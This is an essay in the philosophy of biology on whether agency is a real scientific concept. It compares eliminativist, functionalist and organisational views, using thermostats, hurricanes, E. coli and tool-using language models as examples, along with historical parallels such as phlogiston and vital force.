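# Is agency a scientific concept? Elimination, functional equivalence and the organisation of living things

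## What scientists mean by agency, and three views of its status

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. Philosophers developed the idea to describe people, who act on what they want and believe. Biologists now apply it to bacteria and white blood cells, economists to firms, and engineers to thermostats and software. These researchers may not all be describing the same real property. Some biologists and philosophers treat agency as a mark of life, others as something a well-built machine could have, and others as a psychological term that biology would be better off without.

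### From acting for reasons to sensing and responding

In everyday use, an agent is somebody who does something for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard philosophical version to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action through intention. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson's work also led to a causal theory, in which a movement is an action only if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The climber's desire caused the movement, but not in the right way, so loosening his grip was not an action.

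This is a demanding standard, because Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind, which rules out all other animals and all microbes. But bacteria swim, and swimming seems to be something they do rather than something that happens to them. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a weaker notion, "minimal agency". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. The agent need not have a mental representation of the goal.

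Biology was slow to take up such ideas. Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, follow the historian Jessica Riskin in dating the exclusion of agency to the seventeenth century, when mechanistic thinkers began to picture organisms as clockwork and attribute their activity either to a divine engineer or to their parts. Interest in agency has recently revived strongly. The biologist Sonia Sultan, with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, defines biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence and upkeep by regulating its structures and activities as conditions change. This definition does not involve beliefs, and Sultan insists in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* that it does not imply conscious desire or intention.

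AI researchers went further because they wanted one vocabulary for everything they might build. *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli based on the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, depicts an agent as a box that receives percepts through sensors and acts on its environment through actuators. Mathematically, it is a function *f* : *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of possible histories of percepts and *A* is the set of actions. A toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares meets this definition. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The slides' other examples of agents include humans, robots and thermostats. An engineer who calls a program an agent in this sense therefore claims very little about it.

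The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha sorts all this usage into four concepts:

- **A minimal agent** does something, where the immediate cause of the movement lies inside it. A rat that moves its paw to a lever passes; a rat whose paw a scientist moves does not.
- **An intelligent agent**, the AI sense, changes its behaviour in response to what it senses. More elaborate ones learn, plan and pursue goals.
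- **A rational agent**, the economist's sense, chooses consistently. If it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it prefers *a* to *c*. An observer can then describe its choices as maximising a quantity, utility, whether or not anything inside it does the sum.
- **An intentional agent** acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions, as in Davidson.

The minimal concept of agency is very broad. Hearts beat and mitochondria make fuel, so both count as agents, though a species does not, because extinction happens to it when its members die. The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering accepts a concept this broad and sees agency everywhere. In his account of the physics experiments that searched for free quarks, the magnetic fields and the levitated steel cylinders act just as the physicists do.

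Okasha also separates two motives for calling an organism an agent, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. Some authors want to say what distinguishes organisms from organs, tissues or species, and they claim that organisms really are agents. That claim is about what organisms currently do, so it would also be true of an organism assembled in a laboratory. Other authors treat the organism *as if* it were an agent because this helps to explain how evolution shaped its behaviour. A biologist can say that a mother rat kills a malformed pup because she does not want to waste resources on it, without supposing that the rat has reasoned about it. Treating organisms this way could be very useful even if they are not really agents.

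Okasha points out a separate problem with the claim about reality. The intelligent agent is the concept closest to what the claim's defenders mean, but an immune system and a single cell in a body also respond flexibly and pursue goals. If the aim was to identify what is special about whole organisms, none of the four concepts does so. They leave out autonomy, the sense in which an organism governs itself.

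### Four cases

Four examples will do most of the work of telling the rival views apart.

In a household thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and works a switch that controls the heating. The heating warms the room, and the warmth bends the strip back.

In a hurricane, warm, moist air rises, gives off heat as its vapour condenses, and draws in more air from below. Over a warm sea, the storm keeps its shape for days while matter and energy flow through it.

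The bacterium *Escherichia coli* cannot steer, but it can move up a sugar gradient. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles into a new random direction and swims again. When the sugar concentration around it has been rising, it tumbles less often, so runs up the gradient last longer and on average it moves towards higher concentrations.

A language model is a program that continues text, and it can be set up to use tools in a loop. A person writes a task, and the model produces a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next command. The loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished.

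A bacterium exercises control and keeps itself in existence. A thermostat only exercises control, and a hurricane only keeps itself going, in a loose sense. A language model has far more elaborate control than a thermostat but no more self-maintenance, which is why people who agree about the other three can still disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Goals, and explaining things by them

If agency is the capacity to act towards goals, somebody has to say what a goal is without smuggling in a mind. The usual way is to look at the pattern of behaviour. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls a system goal-directed when it can reach and keep some end state across a range of conditions, including conditions that never in fact arise. He gives two marks of this. Persistence is reaching the end despite disturbances; plasticity is changing route to get there. (Biologists also use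 "plasticity" for the way one set of genes can yield different bodies in different surroundings, a related but separate idea.)

In Fulda's example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. An amoeba hunting smaller cells shows the same pattern with none of the same machinery. A bacterium turned away from sugar soon heads back up the sugar gradient. The language model's loop often behaves this way too. When one command returns an error, the next may try another approach. By contrast, a hurricane that drifts over land weakens, and nothing in it steers it back to warm water.

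The two marks need some care, because a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and few people want to credit marbles with goals. How much flexibility is enough is debatable. Not everyone thinks that being goal-directed makes something an agent, either. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) hold that goal-directedness arises from fields outside the entity, where a field is a physical structure spread out in space, such as a sugar gradient. They distinguish this from *self*-directedness and treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many layers of such structure lie inside the agent.

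A teleological explanation explains something by the goal it serves and not by what caused it. A physiologist can explain why a cheetah turned left by describing nerve signals and muscle, while a teleological explanation is that the cheetah was chasing a gazelle that went left. In Fulda's scheme, such an explanation has the form "system *S* does *φ* in order to reach *ψ* in circumstances *C*", and two conditionals give it its content. If *ψ* had required some other behaviour *φ*\*, then, other things being equal, *S* would have done *φ*\*. If the goal had been *ψ*\*, *S* would have done whatever *ψ*\* required. Experimenters can test such an explanation by holding the goal fixed, changing the circumstances and watching whether the behaviour changes to suit.

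Teleology became disreputable because it had future events causing present ones. Nothing here requires that, but the suspicion remains. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, describe a common compromise in which biologists use "teleonomy" for acting as if one had a goal and reserve "teleology" for actually having one. Naturalising the concept of a goal would improve on this compromise by showing how goals fit into the world that the natural sciences describe.

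Goals also bring norms, which are standards by which an activity can succeed or fail. A cheetah that goes right when the gazelle goes left has made a mistake, but a stone that rolls right has not, because there was nothing it was supposed to do. Norms are the part of agency that is hardest to explain in physical terms, since we can't infer where the stone ought to have gone from any amount of information about where it went.

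Fulda calls a goal extrinsic when a designer or user has set it, as with a guided missile, and intrinsic when it arises from the system itself. He reserves the word "agent" for systems with intrinsic goals, which excludes thermostats. Pickering objects that denying thermostats a purpose of their own is "forced", because their inner arrangement is what makes them keep a room at a constant temperature.

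Pickering has a point that control sits in the loop, since no person needs to stand by. His case is weaker on where the *standard* comes from. Somebody chose twenty degrees, and the thermostat would hold the room at twelve just as reliably. A freezing room need not harm the thermostat, whereas a bacterium that finds no food will eventually starve. The distinction is not absolute, though. Natural selection produced the bacterium's attraction to sugar, so anyone who draws the distinction has to explain why a goal produced by selection is the bacterium's own when a goal produced by engineering is not the thermostat's.

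### Three views and their first verdicts

*Eliminativism* is the view that scientists do not need the concept of agency and should drop it from their explanations. It can be local, covering only biology, or global, covering everything, including people.

*Functional equivalence* is the view that anything that performs the same functions as an agent, organised in the same way, is also an agent, whatever it is made of. On this view, a system made of silicon could be as much an agent as one made of cells.

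According to the *organisational account*, agency is the activity by which a self-producing system regulates its interactions with its surroundings so as to keep existing. On this view, goals and norms come from the need to keep existing, so a system that does not have to maintain its own existence has no goals of its own.

| | Eliminativism | Functional equivalence | Organisational account |
|---|---|---|---|
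| Thermostat | No: a switch and a feedback loop | Barely: it senses and responds, but cannot learn or plan | No: its goal belongs to its users |
| Hurricane | No: physics is enough | No: it does not select among responses | No: it lasts for a time, but does not regulate its exchanges |
| Bacterium | No: chemistry and natural selection are enough | Yes, to a low degree | Yes: a standard example |
| Language model with tools | Global form: no. Local form: no verdict | Yes, to the degree that it has the functions | No: it does not produce or maintain itself |

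On all three views, though for different reasons, a hurricane is not an agent, and a thermostat is at most a marginal one. The views differ mainly on whether a bacterium or a language model is an agent.

The leading eliminativists about agency in biology are DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*. They accept that organisms behave as if directed at goals, but argue that this is adaptation, which natural selection already explains. They keep the word "agency" for humans, and possibly for other animals with complex nervous systems, where psychological explanation is justified, so they are not global eliminativists. Accepting their view does not commit a biologist to any position on whether software has agency.

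On the functional equivalence view, whether a system is an agent depends on which functions count. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning, and argue that together they form a "functional kind", a group of capacities that work as a unit. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva swimming towards light, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. They grant that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents and leave the systems to form the sub-goals, but they treat this as a fact about present machines, not part of what agency is. A defender of the organisational account would reply that the source of a system's goals is the whole issue. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded in 2009 that artificial systems lacked even minimal agency,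 which on their account requires a metabolism that maintains itself.

No one author divides the field into exactly these three views. Different people hold them, often in answer to different questions, and some would object to being placed alongside the others. The division also leaves out two positions. One treats talk of agents as a useful description, to keep wherever it predicts or abbreviates well. Bourrat and Barron defend something close to this for biology. They accept "the heart is for pumping blood" as good shorthand, although a heart cannot maintain itself outside a body and so, by their test, is not even a candidate for having goals. The other position, which Fulda traces to Denis Walsh, treats agency as an irreducible concept that biology needs in its explanations, whatever the underlying machinery turns out to be.

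## What it takes to drop a concept from science, as phlogiston was dropped

Eliminativists rely on precedents in which scientists dropped a concept. In *Eliminative Materialism*, the philosopher Stich explains the view by comparing mental states to phlogiston, caloric fluid and the gods of ancient religions, which seriously mistaken theories led people to believe in. Whether agency belongs on that list depends on why phlogiston is on it and some concepts that look equally doubtful are not.

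### Phlogiston and what replaced it

Phlogiston theory explained burning, rusting and breathing with a single substance. In the version that the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl popularised in the early eighteenth century, everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes in the fire. Charcoal leaves almost no ash because it is nearly all phlogiston. A metal is a compound of phlogiston and a powdery "calx", and it rusts by slowly losing its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal, because phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the calx. Animals breathe phlogiston out. Air can absorb only so much of it, so a candle goes out in a sealed jar, and a mouse dies.

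Chemists had decent reasons to believe in phlogiston. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that for French chemists phlogiston was as real as any other substance. They obtained it through laboratory operations, included it in their table of affinities (a chart of which substances combine most readily) and thought it was made of particles.

Metals were a problem for the theory because a metal gets heavier as it turns into calx, even though it is supposed to be losing phlogiston. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston made bodies lighter, and others that something heavier entered the metal as the phlogiston left. In the 1770s, Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the vessel weighed the same afterwards. It became heavier only when he opened it and air rushed in, so the tin must have taken up some of the air inside. According to an *Encyclopaedia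 Britannica* passage that the blogger Jayarava quotes, Lavoisier followed the gains and losses of weight in tin, lead, phosphorus and sulfur, and showed that oxygen was always involved.

In Lavoisier's theory, burning, rusting and breathing all take in oxygen, whereas earlier chemists thought they released phlogiston. In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, the science writer calls phlogiston theory the mirror image of the oxygen theory, and thinks it was hard to discredit because it was so nearly right. Lavoisier also made mistakes. He thought every acid contained oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none, and he attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, a weightless fluid that he believed oxygen gas released as it combined. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who favoured the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that this fluid was still phlogiston, whatever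 chemists chose to call it.

The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang concludes that chemists gave up phlogiston too early. A review in *Chemistry World* summarises him as saying that they then in effect brought it back under different names. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) sets out his larger claim that a science progresses better when its practitioners keep several incompatible systems going. Chang also doubts the usual history, given in *Britannica*, that practically every chemist had accepted oxygen by 1800. Ball, following Chang, reports that phlogiston had defenders well into the nineteenth century and that even Humphry Davy was sceptical of Lavoisier.

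Chang has a point about the different names. Chemists now say that a metal loses electrons when it rusts, and that a burning fuel releases chemical energy. Earlier chemists used phlogiston to explain some of the same things. But phlogiston was neither electrons nor energy, since calx and ash contain electrons too, and energy is not an ingredient that passes from one body to another and turns calx into metal. Chang's argument is about how long chemists should have kept a rival theory alive, and it gives no reason to think that phlogiston exists. It does make phlogiston a messier example of elimination than philosophers usually suppose.

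### Concepts that survived

Physicists later dropped caloric as well. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, but in 1798 Count Rumford bored a cannon with a blunt drill and found that the friction kept producing heat for as long as the horses turned the machine. In the 1840s, James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat. Physicists kept the concept of heat, because people had always identified heat by its effects, such as a rising thermometer or a burnt finger, and these did not depend on the fluid.

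"Organic" survived in a similar way. Early nineteenth-century chemists called a substance organic if it came from living things, and many of them believed that only a vital force could produce it. In 1828, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, outside the body from ammonium cyanate. One synthesis did not settle the matter, but chemists went on to make many other organic substances. They kept the word "organic" and found that the substances it had always covered were compounds of carbon. The boundary is still slightly arbitrary, since textbooks usually leave out carbon dioxide.

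The gene is a different case because it began as a hidden cause. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 for whatever in the germ cells accounts for inherited traits. Biologists then found that stretches of DNA largely fill this role, but the match is inexact because one stretch can yield several proteins, and stretches can overlap. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, cites the philosopher Ingo Brigandt's view that scientists can rationally change what "gene" refers to, and what they infer from it, as long as the change serves the aims of their research.

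A concept can survive a change of theory in two ways. It may name the phenomenon that needs explaining, as "burning" and "heat" do, in which case a new explanation leaves it in place. Or it may name a supposed cause, and the later theory contains something that does roughly the same job. If the match is close, philosophers call the change a reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of light, which physicists reduced to electromagnetic radiation. If the match is looser, as with the gene, the change is a revision. A concept is eliminated when the later theory contains nothing close to it, as happened with demons, which have no counterpart in modern theories of mental disorder.

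These are points on a continuum, and nobody has a formula for how close is close enough. Timing matters too, since chemists knew long before Lavoisier that metals gain weight when they turn into calx, but they did not abandon phlogiston until they had a better theory.

### Three things that "dropping" can mean

Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but they dropped only the word, since the disease is real and they now call it tuberculosis. With demons, people went further and denied that the thing exists. Weeds, another of the encyclopedia's examples, do exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because a plant is a weed when gardeners don't want it there, and that explains nothing about how it grows.

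William Ramsey, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that cases like weeds are "kind dissolution" rather than eliminativism. One of his examples comes from Paul Griffiths, who does not deny that people feel fear but argues that psychologists should stop treating emotion as a single category, because it lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, and social constructions. Tümkaya objects that Ramsey has the history backwards. On his reading, the founders of eliminativism, including W. V. O. Quine and Richard Rorty, mainly offered a method for deciding when to revise or retire psychological concepts, and any claim about what exists came afterwards.

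Only one of the three claims about agency, that nothing has the capacity to act towards goals, implies that there are no agents. Somebody who proposes that engineers stop calling AI systems "agents" may only want to change a word. A biologist may accept that organisms have the capacity but deny that mentioning it explains anything, which is close to DiFrisco and Gawne's critique.

### Churchland's argument about beliefs and desires

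The best-known attempt to eliminate part of the everyday view of people is Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. The argument has roughly this form:

1. People explain one another's behaviour with an empirical theory, "folk psychology", and beliefs and desires are things that this theory posits.
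2. The theory is probably false, and badly so.
3. A theory as bad as this is unlikely to reduce to neuroscience.
4. So neuroscientists will probably displace it, and conclude that there are no beliefs and desires.

Churchland supports the claim that folk psychology is a theory by writing out some of its laws. One is that if *x* wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, then *x* brings about *q*, unless *x* has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. He compares such laws with the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Both describe regular relations between states, but physicists describe the states with numbers and folk psychologists use propositions.

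He has three reasons for thinking the theory false. First, it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how people catch a ball while running, and it has particular trouble with learning in infants and animals, who have no language in which to frame propositions. Second, it has stagnated. People once explained the wind and the sea by their moods, and since giving that up they have become hardly any better than Sophocles at explaining human behaviour. Third, it does not connect with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and that account does not include beliefs and desires.

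The gaps are the weakest of these reasons. A theory that doesn't explain sleep is incomplete, but that doesn't make it wrong about why somebody went to the shop. Defenders of folk psychology also deny that it has stagnated, because scientific psychologists have built productive research on beliefs and desires. They add that people predict one another very well with folk psychology, and that the best explanation is that it is roughly true. Churchland's side replies that vitalism and phlogiston theory also seemed successful until better theories appeared. That is a fair warning, but it is an objection only once there is a better theory than folk psychology. Churchland himself concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

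Churchland gives more attention to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. A functionalist can say that beliefs do not need to match anything in neuroscience, because they belong to a more abstract level of description. Churchland imagines an alchemist making a similar defence. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. Faced with modern chemistry, the alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, defined by shining, melting and combining with other metals, and that many different materials can be in it. A believer in phlogiston could defend the concept of being "highly phlogisticated" in the same way.

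Churchland is right that the alchemist's defence fails, because calling a category functional does not save it. But he also accepts that the essence of a mind may be its abstract organisation. He objects that nobody has shown folk psychology to be the right description of that organisation. Anyone who defends a concept as functional therefore has to show that the category supports predictions and explanations, which "ensouled by mercury" never did.

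### The same argument about agency

Churchland's law about wanting *p* and doing *q* is already most of an everyday theory of agents, so the argument carries over easily:

1. People have a folk theory of agents.
2. The theory is badly wrong.
3. Nothing in mature science comes close to matching the core of the theory.
4. So there are no agents.

The premise that people have a folk theory is the easiest to defend, because the eliminativist does not need a theory in any strict sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is enough that people share a concept with requirements a thing must meet. The premise can therefore hold even if, as some psychologists and philosophers think, people predict others by imagining themselves in the same situation rather than by applying a theory. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, describes such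 a concept, in which agents decide what to do, and control how they do it, for their own purposes or reasons. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. For example, a man who steals bread to feed his family has less control over what he does than one who steals it for fun.

But this is the everyday concept, and scientists have others. If an engineer defines an agent as a function from percepts to actions, discoveries about human choice can't refute that definition, and neither can an argument against the everyday concept.

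It is harder to show that the theory is badly wrong. Potter lists three features of agency that people commonly call unscientific: control by the whole agent and not just its parts, causation by purposes or mental states, and the ability to have done otherwise. Many scientists and philosophers conclude from these features that agency is an illusion. Potter defends all three. He uses thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria for a system that causes its own actions. He argues that what a brain state means to an animal can explain its behaviour better than the biochemical details can. He also denies that modern physics shows that choices are settled in advance.

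That last defence is the most contentious, but a defender of agency does not need it. A bacterium could act towards a goal in a fully deterministic world, because persistence and plasticity concern what it *would* do if conditions were different. Potter rejects the claim, taken literally, that developing organisms purposively control their own development, so on his view people can misapply the concept without it being empty.

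This is also a reply to Churchland's example of the angry wind. When people stopped thinking of the wind as an agent, they corrected a mistake about the wind, and they could still think of their neighbours as agents. Phlogiston was different, because the word turned out not to apply to any substance.

The argument's weakest claim is that nothing in mature science matches the core of the concept, because whether this is true depends on what the core is. If an agent has to be a chooser whose decisions have no physical causes, scientists have found nothing like it. If an agent is something that reaches a goal by varied routes through its own activity, then a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient is quite a good match. An eliminativist could respond that this match is too easy, since so many things fit the looser description. That may be right, but the objection is then that agency, like weeds,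 is a category with too many and too varied members, not that it has no members, like demons. Even then, untidiness is not always a reason to drop a category, since psychologists keep memory and inference, which are also untidy.

### What the word refers to

Even if all the premises were true, concluding that there are no agents would require a further assumption. People can be very wrong about something that exists, as the ancients were about the stars.

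Philosophers have two main accounts of what connects a word to a thing. On a descriptive account, a word refers to whatever fits most of the beliefs its users associate with it. If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing, which is the result eliminativists want. On a causal-historical account, a word refers to the thing people first applied it to, and later users inherit that connection even if most of their beliefs about the thing are false. On this account, "agent" is almost certain to refer to something, because people have always applied it to one another.

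Stich, once a leading eliminativist about beliefs, came to think that this problem undermines the debate. Nobody can say in a principled way how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing, and people's intuitions about imaginary cases conflict. If so, there is no clear answer to whether neuroscientists would be eliminating beliefs or revising them. *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (Jackson, 2009) discusses Stich's response, which is to reject the step that brought the theory of reference into a debate about minds.

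Ramsey replies that Stich's doubt is as much a problem for believers in folk psychology as for eliminativists, and that by the same standard philosophers would have to give up the distinction between causes and non-causes. He also thinks that clear cases are enough, since people knew, without an agreed theory of reference, that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. This defends elimination in general but gives little support to eliminativism about agency, because agency is not a clear case. The standard examples of agents are people, and nobody in the debate doubts that people exist or that their actions differ from things that happen to them, such as falling downstairs. An eliminativist might do better to take Tümkaya's advice and ask whether scientists should keep using the concept. That question can be answered without a theory of reference, but deciding to drop the concept would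 not show that there are no agents.

### Whether anyone can assert it

Another objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. Asserting something is an act, and an act requires an agent, so anyone who asserts that there are no agents is a counterexample. Critics of Churchland make the same objection about beliefs, arguing that nobody can sincerely assert what they don't believe.

Paul Churchland answers with a parody he owes to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, when people thought vital spirit made a body alive, someone announces that there is no vital spirit. A critic replies that the speaker must then have no vital spirit and be dead, so his words are meaningless noise. The critic has assumed that living requires vital spirit, which the speaker denies. Likewise, a global eliminativist about agency denies that assertion requires an agent, and expects some later theory to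 describe what speakers do in other terms.

The parody shows that the objection is not a proof, but the eliminativist still has to supply that later theory. Biologists eventually explained life without vital spirit, but nobody has yet explained assertion without anyone doing anything. A global eliminativist also needs to describe, without appealing to agency, how scientists design experiments, check results and withdraw mistaken papers. Paul Boghossian made a related argument that if nothing in the head has content, then sentences don't either, so the eliminativist can't call folk psychology *false*. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that this presupposes a theory of meaning that eliminativists can reject, and that the difficulty of finding another makes eliminativism implausible, not incoherent. Global eliminativism about agency also seems implausible rather than incoherent. Local eliminativists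 avoid the problem because they can accept that biologists are agents while denying that bacteria are.

### Vital force as a closer parallel

Vital force is in some ways a better comparison for agency than phlogiston is. Oxygen replaced phlogiston fairly directly, whereas no single concept replaced vital force. Chemists and biologists explained fermentation, digestion and inheritance separately, until there was nothing left for vital force to explain. If scientists drop agency, they will probably do it in the same way, finding one mechanism for how bacteria find sugar and another for how cheetahs hunt. Both concepts also lend themselves to empty explanations. Saying that a bacterium swam towards sugar because it is an agent explains no more than saying that a wound healed because of its vital force.

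When biologists gave up vital force, they gave up a supposed cause of life but still believed that some things are alive. The comparison with vital force therefore counts against agency only where people use the word for a hidden cause that makes an organism pursue goals. If agency is the capacity to pursue goals, it is a phenomenon, like life or heat, and describing the mechanism behind it does not eliminate it.

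A concept can remain in science without explaining much. Biologists have kept the concept of life without agreeing on a definition, and they rarely need it to explain why a cell does one thing rather than another. Agency could likewise be real but explain little.

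## The case for dropping agency from biology

The most detailed case against agency in biology comes from James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Richard Gawne. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), they argue that natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, that mechanisms explain how, and that agency adds nothing to either explanation. They also doubt that any experiment could detect agency in organisms without complex nervous systems.

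### The programme under attack

Many biologists who write about agency think evolutionary theorists have come to neglect organisms. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* describes Denis Walsh's version of this complaint. Evolutionary theorists mostly study populations, which are larger than organisms, and genes, which are smaller. Richard Dawkins went furthest, calling organisms vehicles for genes. Walsh wants a theory in which organisms take part in evolution as agents.

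In 2022 Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that attention to agency could fill gaps in gene-focused research. According to Quanta Magazine, these gaps concern how organisms develop and inherit traits, and how new traits originate.

DiFrisco and Gawne take this work as their main target. They define biological agency as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that every organism has and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. The last part matters because some defenders of agency think that mechanisms and selection can explain agency.

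Critics who want to drop agency from biology set aside several other uses of the word "agency", including those in economics and AI research. They also have little objection to biologists who call a cell an agent because its parts maintain one another. Those biologists use chemistry to explain the cell's agency, and they don't then use agency to explain something else.

DiFrisco and Gawne exempt humans, and perhaps a few other animals such as primates, so their eliminativism is only local. People can invent goals not directly connected to survival or reproduction, such as winning a game, and can tell an investigator what their goals are.

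### Goals as adaptations

Their central argument works like a decision tree. Suppose a biologist claims that some organism is pursuing a goal:

1. If the organism has a mental representation of the goal, psychologists can explain its behaviour in the usual way.
2. If it has no such representation, it behaves as it does because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so, often by way of feedback mechanisms.
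3. If the goal is supposed to be neither represented nor a result of selection, nobody can test whether the organism has it.

On this argument, yeast, ferns and mammals do not share any further kind of goal-directedness that needs the name "agency".

The second branch is ordinary Darwinism. Bacteria that swam up sugar gradients left more descendants than bacteria that didn't, so today's bacteria swim up them. An organism's "goals" are outcomes that raise its inclusive fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. This explanation doesn't require every trait to be an adaptation, and DiFrisco and Gawne accept that chance, mutation and the constraints of development also shape organisms.

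Some organisms seem to pursue goals that are bad for their fitness. Certain insects lay eggs on panes of glass and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. A defender of agency might say that such an insect has a goal of its own, since laying eggs on a car doesn't help it reproduce. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that the behaviour is directed at something only because the same mechanism led earlier insects to water, in surroundings that have since changed.

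Treating goals as adaptations also explains why laying eggs on a car is a mistake. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* connects this idea with "selected-effects" theories, in which a part works properly if it does what selection favoured it for doing. By a similar standard, a goat born with two legs is defective even if it survives.

Male *Antechinus*, which are small marsupials, are a harder case. In the breeding season they mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads, liver damage and bleeding guts, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by making "adaptive responses", so they need to say whether this mating is adaptive. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biologists can only find out by counting offspring,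 which means going back to natural selection. *Antechinus* is also a problem for the idea that agency is a capacity to take part in one's own persistence, because mating is the male's most vigorous activity and it kills him.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, posted on his website, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He thinks of agency as something organisms do, not as a rival explanation of what they do. Ice melts because the movement of water molecules overwhelms the bonds between them, but nobody concludes from this that melting is unreal. In a 2023 review for the John Templeton Foundation, Ball had made the related point that atoms have no emotions, yet people don't take this to show that emotions are illusory.

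Ball's best example is appetite. Hunger is an adaptation, but saying so doesn't explain how hunger arises in the brain or what a hungry animal will do. Similarly, selection explains why hares run from foxes but not why a particular hare turned left. Ball even says that "adaptation as such predicts nothing", because somebody can attribute anything a fox does to an adaptive tendency.

That is an overstatement. Biologists have predicted from selection, for instance, that wasps whose sons compete with one another for mates will produce mostly daughters. But Ball is right that explaining where a property came from is different from saying what it is, and DiFrisco and Gawne blur the two when they call goal-directedness "equivalent to adaptation". Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, identical to a living *E. coli*. It would swim toward sugar just as well, but it would have no ancestors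 and so no adaptations. If goal-directedness *is* adaptation, this bacterium has no goals, which is hard to believe when it does everything the natural one does. It seems better to say that selection produced goal-directedness, a property that organisms have now and that biologists can study in its own right.

But this helps the case for agency less than Ball suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne would have neuroscientists explain the hare's left turn by studying its eyes, brain and muscles; they never proposed to explain it by selection alone. And even if agency is a phenomenon, it may not be a single one. Nobody can yet say exactly what bacteria and hares have in common when they act, the way physicists can for ice and solder when they melt.

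Other critics question how much selection explains. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, challenges the view that natural selection is the only source of adaptation. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* adds that an organism's selective history can leave its internal organisation largely undetermined, and that this organisation can still affect how its descendants evolve. For example, two gene networks might have worked equally well in the past yet respond differently to a new environment. This is a good reason to study development as well as selection, but it would be a reason to talk about agency only if organisms' internal organisation turned out to need that term.

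### Reading goals from behaviour

If selection does not define goals, behaviour may not either. Persistence and plasticity, the two usual marks of goal-directedness, are supposed to let biologists recognise a goal without asking about its history. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that animals tend reliably towards death, from many starting points and despite disturbances, so by these marks death is their goal. Contact with the ground would also count as a goal, since most organisms tend to end up there. DiFrisco and Gawne agree with Samir Okasha that behaviour "heavily underdetermines" goals, meaning that many goals fit the same behaviour. For example, a stem cell that dies before specialising may have failed to reach its goal, or dying may have been its goal.

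Fulda's test is whether the system would have behaved differently if its goal had required it. This test can rule out death as a goal. A hare adjusts its behaviour to get away from a fox, but once it has escaped, it doesn't adjust its behaviour to make sure it dies some other way, even though it will eventually die.

The general worry is harder to answer. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble sugars but are useless to it as food. Its goal could be food, sugar, or anything that triggers the right receptors. Experimenters can find out which chemicals attract it, but this alone doesn't show which destinations are successes and which are mistakes. The appeal to selection has an advantage here, because the attraction evolved through the benefits of food.

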